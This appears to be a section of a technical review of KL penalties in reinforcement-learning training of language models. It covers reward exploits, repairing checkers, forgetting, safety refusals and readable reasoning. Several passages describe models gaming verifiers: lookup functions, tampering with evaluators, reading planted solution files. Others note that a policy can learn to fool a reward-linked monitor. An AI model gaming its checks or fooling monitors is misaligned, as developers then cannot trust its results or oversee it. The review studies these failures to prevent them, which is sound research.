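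### When a stronger penalty makes things worse

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines how training on one prompt affects exploits on others. It compares the share of exploits among accepted responses with the base model's share. Under some conditions, learning from other prompts lowered the share to about 10 percentage points below the base model's. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned it to the base model's level, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten runs.

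The formula predicts this because a strong penalty preserves the base model's ratio of exploits to honest solutions. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when this ratio is lower than the one training would otherwise reach. That was the case under other conditions in its experiments, where GRPO left the share of exploits about 66 points above the base model's level.

The closest comparison on real programming problems rewards the model's confidence in its own output instead of using unit tests. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports training with this reward on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. A model can raise the reward without writing better programs, and in these runs performance collapsed. With a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.005, confidence grew more slowly and the collapse was less severe than at zero, but performance still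 got worse. Both runs ended with almost no variety in the responses.

### A reward without a verifier that needed no penalty

It might seem to follow that any task without a verifier needs a penalty. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, describe an exception. They trained models on mathematical proofs and general instructions, where no program can check a long answer against the key. The policy wrote its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, and the reward was the log-probability it then gave to the known answer $a^*$:

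$$R(z) = \log \pi_\theta(a^*\,|\,x, z)$$

Without a KL penalty, the models' reasoning almost disappeared. On proofs, it shrank from 226 tokens to 5 for Qwen2.5 and from 474 to 9 for Llama 3.2, both models with 3 billion parameters. These counts include the opening and closing tags around the reasoning, so the Qwen model wrote essentially no reasoning. Even so, the models assigned higher probability to the known answers than before, and they did as well as models trained directly on the answers, without reasoning.

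The researchers then raised the KL coefficient. With both models and on both sets of tasks, the reasoning stayed longer but the known answers became less probable. A reward for longer reasoning also made the known answers less probable.

They suggest that the reward favoured short reasoning from the beginning because, for a given problem, the starting models tended to assign a higher probability to the known answer after shorter reasoning. When they first taught the Llama model to predict answers that followed its own reasoning, its reasoning on proofs settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results still only matched those of training without reasoning.

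Neither the log-probability reward nor the confidence reward uses a verifier, but only the confidence reward led to the kind of failure that a KL penalty is meant to prevent. A policy can become more confident while its programs get worse, but it can raise the log-probability of a known answer only by getting better at predicting that answer. With the log-probability reward, the penalty therefore had no exploit to prevent, and it held back learning. It would be worth using only if a developer wanted the reasoning for its own sake.

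This evidence doesn't settle whether a verifier makes the penalty unnecessary. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.001 in every run on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they did not compare training with and without the penalty.

### Repairing the checker instead

On GSM8K, replacing the checker helped more than adding a KL penalty. For the larger model, adding the penalty raised accuracy under the judge from 1.9% to 55.5%, while replacing the judge with the rule raised it to 72.9% without a penalty. For the smaller model, the penalty added 3.5 points and replacing the judge added 31.4. The rule could replace the judge only because the answers were numbers.

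Stricter matching would not help with more complicated answers, because rule-based programs already accept very few wrong answers and stricter rules would reject even more correct ones. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules wherever they work and adding a language model only to recheck what the rules reject. They prefer a model that gives its verdict directly. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a much larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave better results than the alternatives they tried. Training with a strong judge raised scores on their own benchmark by 7% to 18%, depending on the model.

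Hidden tests are the usual fix for code. A single hidden test at $n = 7$ would catch the lookup function above. Errors that affect fewer inputs need more tests. If a wrong program fails on 5% of possible inputs, 20 random hidden tests miss it 36% of the time, and 100 tests miss it 0.6% of the time. Hidden tests don't help if the program can change the evaluator or its result, so the evaluator has to run where the program can't reach it.

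Some loopholes will remain, so developers also look for signs of exploitation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting known loopholes in a task and automatically recording when a model uses one. For example, the designer can leave a hidden file containing the solution and flag any attempt to read it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to tasks that a model does by typing commands. With this method, developers can count exactly how often a model uses the planted loopholes, but they can't detect its use of loopholes the designer doesn't know about.

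A monitor, such as a second language model that reads the responses, might catch unknown exploits. But if the monitor's verdict affects the reward, the policy can learn to fool the monitor too.

Unlike most of these repairs, the KL penalty doesn't require anyone to know what the loophole is. Regular checks against a more reliable judge offer some of the same protection. Huang and colleagues saw the training reward diverge from GPT-4o's because they compared the two at every checkpoint. If the penalty works mainly like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, a team with such a judge can train without the penalty and use the judge to decide when to stop.

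## Whether the penalty preserves other abilities and readable reasoning

A program that checks only final answers, however accurately, gives the same reward whether or not the model can still recall facts, refuse a dangerous request or write its reasoning in one language. Training on mathematics can therefore damage these abilities without lowering the reward. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. A KL penalty might limit this loss by keeping the policy close to a model that still has those abilities.

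### How mathematics training affects other prompts

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update from a mathematics problem can change its answers to any other prompt. Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the log-odds of some token are $a + b/2$ on mathematics prompts and $a/2 + b$ on all others. To raise the log-odds on mathematics prompts by 1, a gradient step raises $a$ by 0.8 and $b$ by 0.4. The log-odds on other prompts also rise by 0.8, although training included no such prompts. Raising $a$ by 1.33 and lowering $b$ by 0.67 would have had the same effect on mathematics prompts and no effect on the others.

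The usual KL penalty can't favour the harmless change, because it measures divergence only on the prompts in the batch, and the two changes produce the same policy on mathematics prompts. The penalty can help only indirectly, by making the overall change smaller.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this objection formally. They prove that the average reward on an old task changes by at most

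$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, on the old task. The usual penalty uses the new task's prompts and the opposite direction. The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee, though. For responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token still allows accuracy to drop by 71 points.

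### Evidence that the penalty helps

Hong, Guo and colleagues (*APO*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher at most training steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. Later those scores began to fall, while the scores with the penalty kept rising. (The paper's sentence on this describes both runs as having the penalty, but its explanation makes sense only if the run without the penalty declined.) The model trained with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks.

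Hong and colleagues attribute both results to forgetting. That explanation is more convincing for the general benchmarks than for MathVista, which tests the kind of reasoning the model was learning. The late fall in MathVista scores could also be due to instability, since scores varied more without the penalty. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies a related failure, in which a policy stops solving training problems it could solve earlier in the same run.

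Hong and colleagues propose weakening the penalty for correct answers to hard problems. Their method multiplies $\beta$ for each correct response by $1 - e^{e(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the share of wrong responses in the group. If one response in eight is correct, it gets 29% of the usual penalty. If four are correct, each of those four gets 74%. Wrong responses keep the full penalty.

With this change and a rule against long wrong answers, the model's MathVista score rose from 57.8% to 66.2%, and its score on MMStar, a general test, rose from 54.1% to 61.3%. The training data also included science questions and charts, so the improvement on MMStar may have come from the data.

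In an experiment by Plyusov and colleagues, the penalty recovered a little over a quarter of the pass@256 that training without it had lost on tasks outside mathematics. Shah and colleagues' results on science questions suggest that the choice of KL estimator also affects performance outside the training domain.

### Why forgetting is often small without a penalty

The 32-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained without a penalty scored 84.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 83.3% for the base model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, it scored 74.4%, compared with 55.1% for the base model and 69.2% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

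These scores give no sign of a broad loss of knowledge. But better reasoning can raise a multiple-choice score even if the model has lost some facts. The tests also don't measure refusals or conversation, and a base model has no instruction tuning to lose.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning with no KL penalty to train an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including common-sense reasoning, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning left those scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

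They argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it learns from the model's own responses. In the earlier addition problem, the closest policy that is always correct keeps the reference model's 4-to-1 ratio between the two methods and diverges from that model by 1.39 nats. Plain policy-gradient training produced a 51-to-1 ratio, which gives a divergence of about 1.54 nats once the policy is always correct. Supervised training on solutions that always add the numbers in order would give 3.0 nats.

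Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct policy, assuming that each round fits the policy almost exactly to its own correct responses. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps instead, which is why the calculation ended at 51 to 1. It can still end up quite close to that policy, as in the figures above.

In these experiments, the divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for language models and 96% for a small image classifier. The classifier was also given supervised training on correct labels calculated to require the least movement from the original model. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on how close the policy stays to the original model,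 whichever training method is used.

A KL penalty may add little, though, if training on the model's own responses already keeps the divergence small. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing* by running GRPO with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0$. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests.

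The balance between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the KL penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. In most cases there was hardly any forgetting for the penalty to prevent. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Countdown, supervised learning from a larger model's solutions lowered its average score on the other tasks by 36.4 points, while GRPO did not lower it. When the same model was trained on instruction following, GRPO lowered that average by 3.4 points, the largest drop GRPO caused in any run on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

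The responses don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training caused little or no forgetting if the model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data. This result is encouraging for asynchronous training, although Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study reinforcement learning on outdated responses.

Other results weaken the evidence for a link between divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though it had only six runs for each model and task. Chen and colleagues also found that the link didn't always hold. One possible reason, illustrated by the two-weight example, is that equal changes on the new task can have very different effects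 on other tasks.

### When reinforcement learning does forget

Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B over the five tasks.

| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss in points |
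|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GRPO without it | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |

They report that, across three model sizes, the penalty made learning worse without consistently improving final accuracy. For this model, however, the penalty prevented about two fifths of the forgetting. Nearly all the gain in average final accuracy came from navigation, where the model finished at 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without. The penalty lowered final accuracy on medical questions and puzzles.

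GRPO without a penalty also damaged abilities the model had before the five tasks. Its average score on general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. Its score on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 56.9% to 65.1%, but its score on a test about everyday photographs fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

As an alternative, Luo and colleagues mark the weights that moved most during each task and penalise later changes to them. This raised final accuracy to 67.3%, from 55.9% for the same algorithm without protection. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. But the method has no weights to protect until the first task is finished, so it would do nothing in a single run on mathematics.

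### Whether the model still refuses harmful requests

Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study that Amazon published, offer both a theorem and experiments on safety. The theorem compares the reference model with the ideal policy under a KL penalty. It groups responses into reasoning paths and assumes that each path has a fixed chance $g$ of succeeding and a fixed chance $s$ of being safe. For a given prompt, the safety rate then changes by

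$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

with both quantities computed under the reference model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This holds for any positive $\beta$, so the guarantee comes from independence and not from the strength of the penalty.

Without independence, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the change. If $\beta$ is very small and each path is either always right or always wrong, the limit is $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. When $p$ is 50% or lower, the limit is at least 1, which rules nothing out because a safety rate can't change by more than 1. Even when $p$ is 90%, the limit allows a change of 33 percentage points.

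The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A mathematics verifier would not reward any answer to a harmful request, so the ideal policy would answer it exactly as the reference model does. In training, harmful requests don't appear in the batch, so neither the reward nor the penalty acts on them. The model's answers to them can still change because all prompts share the same weights, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

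Cho and colleagues gave models harmful instructions from five datasets and used two automatic judges to rate the answers. Reinforcement learning lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. The changes differed widely between models. The table gives the rate on BeaverTails, the largest dataset, with 1,000 instructions.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
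|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
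| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On this dataset, the rate of harmful answers fell only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had started with the highest rate. It rose in the other four reinforcement-learning runs. Three of those increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the 5.8-point rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is about four standard errors. That run used a $\beta$ of 0.001, so a penalty of the usual size didn't prevent the increase.

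The comparison with supervised training is also uneven because the models improved by different amounts. With reinforcement learning, the same 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH problems, while the two supervised models exceeded 91%. The reinforcement-learning model barely changed, so it had little chance to forget. Cho and colleagues kept a KL penalty in their own runs and didn't compare them with runs at $\beta = 0$, so we can't tell from the study whether the penalty protected the refusals.

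### Whether people can still read the reasoning

The best-known case of unreadable reasoning occurred in a model trained with a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, sometimes switching between Chinese and English within one response. Mixing languages did not reduce the reward for a correct answer.

GRPO's form of the penalty is poorly suited to preventing language mixing because it only weakly discourages tokens that have become more common. If a correct solution contains an unexpected Chinese word, the reward raises that word's probability far more than the penalty lowers it. The reference resets didn't help either, because each new reference already included whatever mixing the policy had learned.

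For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. It made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still uses a similar reward for reasoning and tool-use tasks, along with a penalty on length. The reward addresses only the choice of language, so reasoning written entirely in the intended language can earn it in full and still be impossible to follow.

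*DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that *top-p sampling* helps preserve language consistency when the trainer excludes the same tokens as the sampler. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 95% and, at some position, a Chinese word has a probability of 1% while more likely English words cover 97%. The sampler never draws the Chinese word there, so a correct answer can't reinforce it. This works only while the word is rare, because a word with a probability of 20% would normally be included. The paper gives no figures for the effect.

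A stronger KL penalty can preserve some features of the reasoning, such as its length in the runs by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. A language reward more directly targets the feature that readers care about, and it leaves the model free to change its methods.

### Mixing other tasks into training

Developers can also protect other abilities by training on them at the same time. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this balances performance across domains and avoids the forgetting common in multi-stage training. The paper reports no comparison with separate stages.

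In the two-weight example, a single general prompt in the batch would distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one. Mixed training therefore corrects the main weakness of a penalty computed only on mathematics prompts. It can also improve the other abilities, whereas a penalty can at best preserve them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out that low forgetting doesn't prove that training on tasks one after another works as well as training on them together.

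DeepSeek's use of separate specialists also limits the damage before the mixed stage begins. A mathematics specialist that has become bad at conversation does not harm the final model, because that model learns only mathematics from the specialist's responses. Models trained on the specialists' responses performed slightly worse than the specialists, but the later reinforcement learning eliminated the difference.

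*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified case of mixing old data into training, where a model must keep an old behaviour while learning a new one. In supervised training, if a share $\lambda$ of the data comes from the old behaviour, the ideal model gives that behaviour a weight of $\lambda$. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, adding old data doesn't change the ideal model, and helps only because real batches are finite. But this result assumes that the training target already includes the old behaviour, and a verifier for mathematics provides no such target for conversation or refusals.

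The drawback of mixing is that each added task needs prompts and a way to score the responses. DeepSeek uses a language model to judge general tasks, so adding them to protect other abilities can bring back the original reason for a KL penalty, at least on those tasks.

A developer could avoid the judge by adding general prompts that have no reward, only the KL penalty. Li and colleagues do something similar with mathematics problems that the starting model already solves. Luo and colleagues note that data from earlier tasks is often unavailable because of privacy or cost, but a developer that did its own instruction tuning already has suitable prompts. The developer would need to run the reference model only on these prompts, and could leave the mathematics problems without a penalty.
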